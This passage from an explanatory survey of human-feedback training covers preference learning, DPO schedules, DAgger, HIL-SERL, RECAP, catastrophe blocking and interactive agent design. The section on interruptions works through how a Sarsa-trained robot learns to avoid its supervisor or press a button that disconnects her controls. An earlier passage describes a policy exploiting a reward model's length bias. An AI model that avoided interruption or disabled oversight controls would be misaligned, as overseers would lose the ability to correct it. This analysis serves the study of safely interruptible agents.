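Asking people to compare more clips during training can't help if the agent never does anything better, because there is no good clip to prefer. This is a risk in games where rewards are hard to find by chance. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addresses this by first training the agent to imitate an expert, then training the reward model on both demonstrations and preferences. Its agents learned to play games that need a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

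The Pong test is good evidence that a reward model needs judgements of the agent's later behaviour. It is weaker evidence about people, because a program gave the judgements and its standards, unlike people's, could not change during training. People also work at an uneven pace. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may have concentrated the human answers on a narrow range of situations, which would partly explain why human feedback was often slightly less effective than the program's in the Atari games.

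### Offline, iterated and online training of language models

With a language model, people usually compare two replies to the same prompt. The policy update maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce replies very different from the ones people judged, but it doesn't give the reward model any information about such replies.

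Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, distinguish three schedules. In *offline* training, the team collects all the preferences before training the policy, using replies from the starting model. In *iterated* training, which they call periodic, the team alternates between training and collecting preferences on the improved model's replies. In *online* training, the team switches between the two after every small batch. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines online training more broadly, as any training during which the team can collect further preferences.

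Many comparisons of these schedules use *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. DPO treats

β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

as the reward for reply y to prompt x, where π is the current policy, π_ref is normally the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. It puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, if β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other, the rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14. The formula then gives the preferred reply a 53% chance of winning, so training continues to push the two probabilities apart.

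Offline DPO can learn entirely from replies collected before training. Iterated and online DPO use replies generated during training, but a person doesn't have to judge them. In most recent experiments, a fixed model or an automatic check does. These experiments test whether training needs judgements of the policy's current behaviour, not whether people need to keep giving them.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the replies. They started from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate versions for mathematics and for open-ended requests. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a fixed reward model scored the other replies. The win rates below are adjusted for length and come from AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model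 compares replies with reference answers.

| Source of the replies | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Starting model only (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Copy updated every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Copy updated at every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Updating the copy only occasionally gave most of the benefit of updating it at every step. In mathematics, updating it every 100 steps still gave 58.9%. For open-ended requests, that interval made training too unstable with the settings used.

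The policy still exploited the fixed reward model when training used new replies. The reward model tended to score long answers higher, and replies tended to grow longer during iterated and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the effect by using a length-corrected score to choose checkpoints. A person who kept judging the replies might have started to penalise padding, but the experiment didn't include one.

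### Where offline training holds up

Part of the advantage of iterated training may come from the model that judges the replies. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used the same initial preferences for offline and iterated DPO, with a larger reward model simulating the people. For the iterated version, they fitted a separate preference model to those preferences and used it to label new replies in three rounds. The iterated version received no further judgements from the simulated people, but its average win rate was 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for the offline version.

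The separate preference model predicted the simulated people's judgements better than a policy trained with offline DPO did. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another policy offline, using the preference model's probabilities as well as the original labels. The probabilities add information about how close each choice was. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, which closed only about half the gap with iterated DPO, although they describe the two methods as comparable. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 hours for iterated DPO.

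Iteration can also compound labelling errors. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 45% of the initial labels, the iterated policy's win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third, while offline DPO reached 37.6%. The unreliable preference model had labelled every new batch. With 30% of the labels reversed, iteration still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. New replies are therefore useful only if the preference model is reliable enough, and a team that can't check its preference model may be safer with the original labels.

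The policy's own ability matters too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared training on a model's own replies with training on replies from an existing dataset. The same preference model labelled both sets. These are the changes in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points:

| Model and stage | Existing replies | The model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
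| Llama-3, first round | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr, first round | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr, second round, after a first round on existing replies | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, first round | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. At first, a model benefits from seeing a wide range of good and bad replies. Once it can write reasonable replies itself, it benefits more from high-quality comparisons, which its own replies can now provide. The results for Zephyr fit this well, since the better source changed after one round. Phi-2 may not have reached the later stage. A weak model's own replies may not include anything worth preferring, which resembles the exploration problem in Atari.

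*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) is similarly cautious. It reports that relying too heavily on a model's own replies can make training unstable, and it leaves open the question of when those replies help.

### New judgements throughout training

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, come closer to the Pong test because they collected new judgements on the current model's replies. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their full online method matched offline training with 200,000. They also predict that a million choices would match offline training with a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

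The tenfold saving can't all be due to timing, because the full method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to select informative pairs of replies. It also adds a small positive number to each training signal, because without it, online training eventually collapsed unless the researchers slowed it down or went back to an earlier checkpoint.

This experiment also used simulated people. A reward model trained on real human feedback made the choices. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the one being trained. The reward model could respond immediately, but real people would have to keep up with the training run. The method collects choices in batches of 64, so 20,000 choices make about 312 batches. If 64 people each took a minute per choice, they would need just over five hours, not counting the time for training between batches. That seems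 feasible for a company, but much less so for a single designer.

### Letting people choose what to compare

An algorithm usually chooses the questions, even when they continue throughout training. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that lets the trainer choose them too. In the paper's example, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over at first. If the trainer only compares standing with lying down, the robot learns to stand still. Comparing crawling forward with lying still would train the reward model to favour movement too.

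The display arranges the current clips in a ring, with similar behaviours clustered together. The trainer clicks on clusters or single clips to form two groups, watches the videos, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, for which the predictions of several reward models differ, and coloured lines mark comparisons the trainer has already made. If one group has five clips and the other has three, the program turns the answer into five preferences between pairs of clips, enough to include every clip. Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all fifteen possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

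Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested the display. They had to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. Each person used both the new display and the standard method of comparing two clips, and the researchers varied which came first. With each method, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds. After every round, the program trained the models for about two minutes and produced new clips.

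Policies trained with the new display earned an average of 1,043 on Hopper's true reward function, compared with 648 for policies trained with pairs of clips. This 60.9% difference is the source of the reported 60% improvement. The figure compares averages and isn't an upper limit, although the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's announcement, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, describes it as "up to 60%".

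The new display produced the better policy for seven of the ten people. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable would occur about 17% of the time. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for this result, given the small number of participants.

Participants gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the new display than with pairs, and a smaller share of them contradicted the true reward (10.8% compared with 12.8%). They rated the new display more efficient and useful but harder to use. One participant, who used it to train the best policy of all, also found it more mentally demanding.

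Kompatscher and colleagues report a larger improvement, 69%, with simulated trainers in six tasks. This figure probably overstates how much the display helps, because the simulated trainer chose its groups by their true rewards, which a real person can't see. When the researchers limited both methods to the same number of preferences, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Much of the benefit may therefore come from collecting more preferences per minute.

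Both methods in the human study collected feedback throughout training, so the study can't show whether this works better than asking every question at the start. It only shows how people might make better use of the time they spend giving feedback.

### What a preference leaves out

Suppose that one clip shows a robot hitting a person hard and another shows it hitting the person gently. The trainer can prefer the gentle blow or call the clips equal, but neither answer shows that both are unacceptable. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this either, because it uses only the difference between the clips' total rewards. A clip with a total of 2 has a 73% chance of being preferred to one with a total of 1, and the chance is the same for totals of −98 and −99. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same amount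 to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves all the preferences unchanged. A team could include an acceptable alternative, such as a clip in which the robot stands still, so that the trainer could rank both blows below it.

A preference also doesn't show why the trainer chose one clip over another. In the Hopper task, a trainer might choose a clip because the robot moved further or, if the distances were about equal, because it jumped higher. The program records the same answer in both cases. If the robots that move further also jump higher in most of the clips, the reward model may give too much weight to height. Clips in which a robot jumps high without moving forward would help to separate the effects of height and distance.

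A single answer also doesn't show how strong the preference is. The formula estimates strength from how consistently people choose one option. If a careful trainer always picks a reply that is only slightly better, the reward model learns a large difference, while a more important difference that people often overlook will seem small.

Finally, a preference covers only what the clip shows. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw happen, so the contractors could still prefer a clip that ended just before a crash. In the game Q*bert, their agent never learned to pass the first level from human feedback. They suggest the short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

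## Taking over, correcting and stopping a learning agent

In an *intervention*, a person overrides or blocks the agent's action while it runs, whereas rating the agent or comparing two clips leaves the agent in control. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) sorts human teaching by who is in control. The person has full control during a demonstration, the agent has it during evaluative feedback, and the two share it when the person can intervene. Shared control lets the person prevent a crash instead of criticising it afterwards, but the agent then learns partly from actions it did not choose.

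### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to use human control is to record a person doing the task and train a policy to copy the recordings, which is called *behavioural cloning*. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the policy makes a small error and drifts towards the edge, it reaches states the driver never visited. Its next action there may be little better than a guess and can take it further off course.

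Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost. Let ε be the average probability, over the states that the expert visits, that the copy chooses a different action from the expert. Then

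J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.01 × 100² = 100. That is the most any policy can incur in 100 steps, so an error rate of 1% guarantees nothing. For instance, a copy might always get the first step wrong but match the expert everywhere else on the expert's route. Its average error is 1%, but if it can't get back to that route, it may incur the full cost at all 100 steps. If the chance of error is instead 1% at every step, and the first error is just as irreversible, the expected cost is about 37.

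A policy that errs 1% of the time in the states *it* visits has a better guarantee. Its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake wastes one step and the expert can then carry on as before, u is 1 and the extra cost is at most 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can reach 100, and the limit is again 100. The improvement from εT² to εT therefore depends on the expert being able to recover from the robot's mistakes, for example when it has knocked a cup sideways rather than smashed it.

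### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for getting training data from the states that the learner visits:

1. The expert does the task, and the program trains a policy to copy the recordings.
2. The policy does the task, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each state it reached.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

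The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't keep visiting states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uεT plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy over the states from all the rounds. ε could well be higher than the error on the expert's own route, because the learner's states are more varied. The proof assumes that the expert can answer in every state and that the training error is *strongly convex*, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. The simplest version also assumes unlimited practice in each round. Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so for most current robots the result gives reason to expect DAgger to help but doesn't guarantee it.

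Ross and colleagues tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and each method received one lap, or about 1,000 images, per round. A program trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. At five images a second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes to drive.

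In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy that only copied its recordings often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's later rounds included those stuck positions, and the policy learned to escape from them. When the expert controlled some of the steps, with its share halving each round, the average distance rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long.

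### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for a human expert, who may have to say how they would steer while the kart goes somewhere else. In a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), the person watches and takes the controls when the policy is doing badly. The program then trains on the takeovers as extra demonstrations. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues argue in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2022) that feedback on the learner's own attempts reduces the mismatch between the states the teacher encounters and those the learner encounters. They also warn that teachers can be inconsistent or make mistakes, and must adapt to a robot whose behaviour keeps changing.

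The person no longer has to label every state, but must notice trouble in time. A late takeover shows the robot how to escape from a bad position, but not how to avoid it. DAgger's guarantee also assumes a label for every visited state, so it doesn't directly cover a method that gets labels only when someone steps in.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two alternatives. ThriftyDAgger decides when intervention is needed by measuring how novel and how risky the situation is. This could save the person from watching constantly, if the measures catch the situations where the robot needs help. RLIF leaves the decision with the person and gives the agent a negative reward when an intervention begins. The agent learns from this reward with an off-policy rule. The corrections therefore don't have to be nearly perfect, since even a clumsy operator can recognise that the robot is about to drop something.

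### HIL-SERL, step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. In one of its tasks, a robot arm has to push a memory card into a slot on a computer's motherboard. Training goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually takes five minutes. These train a classifier that gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
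2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a *demonstration buffer*.
3. The robot starts to practise. Its policy receives small camera images and readings of the arm's position, while the operator supervises the robot.
4. If the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it can't recover, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held controller that moves in three dimensions, and later returns control.
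5. The system stores the operator's actions in both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for the robot's practice. The robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer.
6. The learning program takes half of every training batch from each buffer, updates its Q-values and policy, and periodically sends the new policy to the robot.

Storing a correction twice gives it extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the practice buffer holds 20,000, a demonstrated step is 10 times as likely to enter a batch as one of the robot's own steps, and a correction is 11 times as likely.

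However, the robot follows its Q-values rather than simply copying the corrections, so it can depart from a correction if it finds something better. HG-DAgger has no reward to show that a correction was slow or clumsy.

The operator's takeovers are long at first, then become shorter and rarer. Luo and colleagues report that the share of steps under human control, averaged over 20 episodes, falls to zero, whereas with HG-DAgger it does not consistently fall. But the operator decides when to step in and deliberately does so less as the robot improves, so a falling rate partly reflects the operator's choices. The tests of the finished policies, with 100 trials per task, are better evidence of how well the robot performs.

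| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

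HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds across the tasks compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. A perfect score in 100 trials does not rule out rare failures, since a robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

Luo and colleagues give HG-DAgger's average success as 49.7%. This includes two tasks, flipping an object in a pan and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, in which the comparison policy only copied recorded demonstrations. Without those two tasks, the average is 54.2%. HIL-SERL used 30 recorded demonstrations for the Jenga task instead of live corrections, so its success there isn't evidence that corrections help.

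The best evidence that corrections help is a test that removed them and provided 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. The success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on the pan task. A good flip is largely a planned movement, whereas the other two tasks require the robot to keep adjusting as parts touch. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

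The training times also roughly show how much of the operator's time is needed, because the operator supervises while the robot practises. The memory-card policy took 1.5 hours, plus a few minutes for the demonstrations and classifier examples. The 12 policies, trained separately, took 23.75 hours in total. Each started from scratch, and Luo and colleagues did not test them in unstructured settings, so training the robot to work in a cluttered workshop might take many more hours.

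### Corrections for large robot models

In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a robot that already had general skills. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before learning a particular task, the model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots.

Their method, RECAP, then improves the model in rounds. The robot attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If the next 50 steps go sufficiently better than predicted, the program labels the action "positive", and otherwise "negative". The model learns to produce either kind of action depending on the label, and during use the program sets the label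 to "positive". The model changes only between rounds, so an expert can't see the effect of a correction until the next round.

RECAP always gives corrections the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. This is reasonable if experts always act well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene inconsistently. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and introduce solutions that the robot hasn't found, and rely on the robot's own practice to make it faster. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP for humanoid robots in shops, keeps the same rule. In HIL-SERL, by contrast, a poor correction can still get a low Q-value.

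A robot trained to fold cardboard boxes in a factory went through two rounds of training, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with expert interventions. The number of successful boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second. The final robot folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit in about 90% of attempts. If a supervised attempt takes five to ten minutes, the 360 in each round require 30 to 60 hours of an expert's attention, or 60 to 120 hours in total.

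RECAP also worked without corrections. Amin and colleagues used it to increase the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50% in two rounds, with 300 attempts per round on four robots. In another test, the robot folded a shirt with its collar facing up with 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts. People still judged the attempts and reset the scenes. The box experiment has no comparison without corrections, so it can't show how much the expert's hours added.

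Later systems are designed to learn more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the robot's value estimates around the actions that people choose, and compares this approach with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks. For each task, people first give 20 successful demonstrations, then correct the robot as it practices. If each demonstration lasts ten seconds, all 20 take just over three minutes, so people probably spend nearly all their time supervising the practice.

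*UniIntervene++* tries to reduce human supervision by training a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over for safety. The second agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so its judgement may be worst early on, when the robot needs the most help. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises several earlier systems for making the robot learn a whole task by reinforcement learning. Dividing the task into stages could limit practice, and therefore supervision, to the difficult parts.

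### Blocking dangerous actions

A correction shows the agent a better action, while a block only has to prevent a bad one. An operator can miss half of a robot's clumsy movements and still teach it a lot, but someone guarding against catastrophes has to catch every one.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents to play Atari games without any catastrophes. A person oversaw the agent for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions. According to Waytowich and colleagues, each block replaced the action with another and gave the agent a negative reward. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking as training continued.

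When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on other data. Once an agent has learned to avoid a mistake, it stops producing examples of it, so it may forget the lesson and have to make the mistake again. A separate blocker can keep working even when the agent's policy forgets.

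Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would require an infeasible amount of human labour in more challenging environments. Suppose that the classifier needs 100 examples of catastrophic actions and that a person takes one second to check each action. If one action in 100 is catastrophic, the person needs just under three hours, but if one in 10,000 is, they need about 278 hours. The rarer catastrophic actions are, the more labour it takes to find examples, and the negative reward makes them rarer by teaching the agent to avoid them.

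The classifier also has to catch nearly every catastrophic attempt. If it has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will get past it. Its accuracy may also fall as the agent improves and reaches states that did not occur during the four hours of oversight. Recorded demonstrations have the same weakness. As in DAgger, the person could label some of the later states, but that would take more of their time.

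Blocking an action is useful only if something safer can replace it. Near a cliff edge, preventing a car from accelerating won't help if it is already going too fast to stop. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system that looks for unsafe states rather than unsafe actions. When its classifier detects one, a policy trained on human demonstrations takes control. That policy's steps go into the learning agent's replay buffer, so the agent can learn from them. Blocking an action and taking control both let training continue, unlike pausing the training run, which stops the updates.

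### How interruptions change what an agent learns

Stopping a robot can teach it to avoid the place where people stop it. Suppose the three-cell corridor has a side passage from S0 that reaches the goal in three steps instead of two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the side passage 0.81. During training, a technician often needs to cross the corridor, so on half of the robot's visits to S1 she takes over and sends it back to S0.

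Q-learning still learns the direct route. On the other visits, the robot goes right from S1 and reaches the goal, so Q(S1, right) approaches 1. Since the update uses the value of the best next action, Q(S0, right) approaches 0.9, as it would without her.

Sarsa's update counts the action she imposes. If the technician sends the robot back, its best option from S0 is worth at most 0.81 once Sarsa has come to prefer the side passage, so going left from S1 is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Leaving out exploratory steps, the average value of reaching S1 is

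0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.729 ≈ 0.865,

and Q(S0, right) approaches 0.9 × 0.865 ≈ 0.78. This is less than 0.81, so the robot learns to take the side passage. The preference changes when the technician intervenes on more than about 37% of visits.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study how to prevent this. Roughly, they call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, even though people keep interrupting it. Q-learning meets this definition as long as the robot still tries every action in every state often enough. If the technician sent it back on every visit to S1, it would never discover that going right from there leads to the goal. Standard Sarsa doesn't meet the definition, but a small change fixes this by making the update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.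 HIL-SERL's update also uses the next action that the robot's policy would choose, even during a takeover.

Whether a team wants this property depends on why people interrupt. If the technician will be gone after training, Q-learning has found the better route. If she will always be there, the side passage is better, and Sarsa's robot will reach the goal sooner on average. Safe interruptibility is the right aim when interruptions are part of training or a safety measure, and the robot shouldn't treat them as obstacles in its task.

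Q-learning loses this protection if interventions affect the reward. Suppose the program deducts 0.2 from the reward for entering S1 whenever the technician then takes over. The average deduction is 0.1, so the direct route is now worth 0.8, and Q-learning prefers the side passage too. RLIF and the blocking method of Saunders and colleagues deliberately use negative rewards to produce this kind of avoidance. That is sensible if people intervene because the robot did something wrong, but not if they just need to cross the corridor.

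Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the question to any case where the action that occurs differs from the one the policy chose. They find that some algorithms, such as Q-learning, ignore the modifications completely, while others avoid, to varying degrees, those that reduce reward. An algorithm that tries out whole policies and keeps the highest-scoring one does avoid them. In the corridor, a policy that always tries the direct route scores about 0.76 with the technician present, so such an algorithm would choose the side passage.

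The same calculation applies if a button that disconnects the technician's controls replaces the side passage in S0. Pressing it takes one step and the direct route takes two more, so this plan is also worth 0.81. Sarsa would learn to press the button, and Q-learning would not. The difference comes entirely from which next action the update uses, and neither algorithm has a goal of escaping supervision.

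Help can also distort learning. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long takeovers to complete the task, because this makes the robot's value estimates too high and training unstable. RECAP may face a similar problem, since its second network can learn from whole attempts that include corrections. If an expert always rescues a crumpled box within 20 seconds, the network may treat crumpling as a 20-second delay, even if the robot would have failed on its own. Attempts without an expert counter this error, because a crumpled box that the robot can't fix then counts as a failure.

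## Prototyping with an agent that is still learning

The learning rule takes ratings, preferences and corrections as data. A designer can also change the conditions the rule works under, such as the reward, the task, the agent's tools, the training data, or settings like the learning rate. *Interactive prototyping* means making such a change during training, seeing how it affects learning, and using the result to choose the next change. A designer might give the corridor robot a bonus of 0.3 for entering S1, notice after some practice that it has started to shuttle, and cut the bonus to 0.2.

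The participants who redesigned the race car couldn't work this way, because they only saw a driver that had stopped learning. Researchers have built systems that come closer to allowing this for video games, sound design and neural network training. In some of these systems a change takes effect within seconds, while some game developers wait weeks to see the result.

### A game about training robots

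NERO, released in June 2005, is a video game based on this kind of prototyping. The player trains a team of virtual robots, then sends it into combat against teams other players have trained. In *Real-Time Learning in the NERO Video Game*, Stanley, Cornelius and colleagues describe the training as a series of exercises that the player customises while the robots adapt in real time.

Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005), in *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*, point out that characters in most games follow a script, so players can keep exploiting the same weakness. The robots in NERO learn by *neuroevolution*. The program keeps a population of neural networks and makes new ones by combining and altering those that perform well. The networks can also become more complex during the game.

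In *The NERO Video Game*, Stanley, Karpov and colleagues report more than 50,000 downloads of the game, so people outside research laboratories were evidently willing to train agents for fun. The download count doesn't show whether players who kept adjusting the exercises ended up with better teams than players who left the robots to practise.

### Building behaviours in stages

Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, let a person build a complicated skill out of simpler ones. Their test was Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to come down gently between two flags. Training goes as follows:

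1. The person watches videos of the craft flying at random and looks for a useful state, such as being level and almost stationary. They label about 400 frames as showing or not showing it.
2. A classifier learns to recognise the state, and its output becomes the reward for a new policy, which learns to reach the state and stay there.
3. The person watches the new policy and looks for the next state worth labelling.
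4. When there are enough behaviours, the person demonstrates the whole task by choosing which behaviour to run next. The program previews where each one would take the craft.

The first policy learned to steady the craft but sometimes drifted sideways. Rahtz and colleagues labelled examples of this drift to train two more policies that flew steadily left and right. A fourth behaviour switched the engines off for the final drop. A designer who had to specify every behaviour before training could not have used the drift, because it appeared only after the first policy had learned something.

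The program also treated each choice in the demonstrations as a preference for one preview over the others, and trained a reward model on these preferences. Demonstrating eight landings took about 15 minutes, and the final training took 90 minutes. In all three runs, the resulting policy landed successfully in over 90% of episodes.

With 15 minutes of human time, preference learning from ordinary clips succeeded in only one of three runs. In the other two, the craft learned to hover, so the person never saw a landing to prefer. DAgger learned to land but often crashed or missed the target. The comparison leaves out the roughly one hour spent making the four behaviours. In that hour, a person could have made another 720 to 1,200 comparisons at three to five seconds per comparison. More comparisons between hovering clips might not have helped, but a fair test would have included them.

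### Sound designers and an agent that turns the knobs

A software synthesiser can have dozens of settings, and the effect of one may depend on the others. In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2019) built an agent that adjusts the settings while a sound designer listens and rates the changes. The designer wants an interesting sound, so the agent is useful only while it learns, and every session starts with an untrained one.

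The first prototype controlled 12 hidden settings with three levels each, which makes 531,441 combinations. It learned with Sarsa, using the designer's clicks on a plus or minus button as the reward. Four experts tried three versions, ranging from one that always moved at random to one that always took the best-known action. Only one expert noticed the randomness, and the other three could not tell the versions apart. All four found that the agents did not always react properly to feedback.

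Three of the experts clicked every 2.6 seconds on average, which produced about 136 clicks in a session of just under six minutes. The learning rule stored each combination of settings separately, so most clicks could not affect what the agent did with the next sound. The sound changed immediately after every click, but the agent learned too little for the experts to notice.

The second prototype, Co-Explorer, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts the designer's ratings, using a method developed from TAMER. Designers could rate the agent's recent moves, mark a region of settings as interesting, return to an earlier sound, jump somewhere unexplored, turn the knobs themselves, or wipe the agent's memory. They could also let it run alone at ten moves a second.

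In a workshop, 12 professionals let the agent run alone for an average of 13 minutes of a 25-minute task. They rated its moves between 54 and 1,489 times. Three wanted it to react to feedback faster, and one of these could not feel that it was contributing at all. Five wanted it to move more slowly so that they could rate it more precisely. A designer may therefore need to slow down the agent's visible behaviour while speeding up its learning.

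Returning to an earlier sound restored the settings but not what the agent had learned up to that point. Wiping the agent's memory deleted everything it had learned, so a designer who regretted their last ten ratings had to keep them or lose all the others too. Scurto and colleagues studied how people worked, mostly through observation and journals, and did not analyse the quality of the sounds, so we can't tell from the workshop whether these controls led to better sounds.

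### Agents that test game levels

Level designers need to know whether players can get through a level, and may wait days or weeks for people to test it. In 2022, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts proposed an agent that learns to test levels by copying the designer. They based it on DAgger, as described in *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*. The designer plays the level, watches the agent try, and takes back the controller to correct it. When the agent is good enough, the designer changes the level and watches how well the agent plays the new version.

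Sestini and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, using both a simple reward for approaching the goal and a detailed one that they tuned by hand. These are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Copying the designer | Simple reward | Tuned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door and reach the goal | 95% success after 1 minute | 91% after 5 hours | 95% after 4.5 hours |
| Follow a route with several steps | 90% after 4 minutes | 0% after 18 hours | 92% after 14 hours |
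| Cross a city whose layout keeps changing | 81% after 13 minutes | 0% after 16 hours | 86% after 4 hours |

The difference in training time is large enough to change how a designer works, because they can see the result of a correction before forgetting why they made it. The success rates are less one-sided, and the agent trained with the tuned reward did slightly better in two tasks. That agent also followed the demonstrated route through the city more closely than the imitation agent did, which weakens the argument that imitation gives designers more control. But the training times don't include the work of writing and tuning the reward.

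Sixteen designers then watched a video of the method, without trying it, and answered a survey. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs as most important (6.81) and control over the agent's behaviour as least important (4.18). One designer objected that demonstrations take time and that a level designer shouldn't have to show an agent how to recover from mistakes, though DAgger depends on such demonstrations.

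### What game developers say gets in the way

For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create game agents at large studios, independent studios and industrial research laboratories. *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021) picks out two obstacles from those interviews: too little expressive control over what agents do, and workflows that don't suit designers. A small change to the reward can mean training again from scratch, sometimes for weeks on many machines.

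The survey at Electronic Arts seems to contradict the demand for control because it was about agents that test levels. Finding unexpected routes is part of a testing agent's job, whereas a companion character that scrapes along every wall spoils the story even if it arrives on time.

Aytemiz and colleagues worked on this wall-scraping problem in a simple two-dimensional task. A designer would usually combine two rewards,

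total reward = A × style + B × task,

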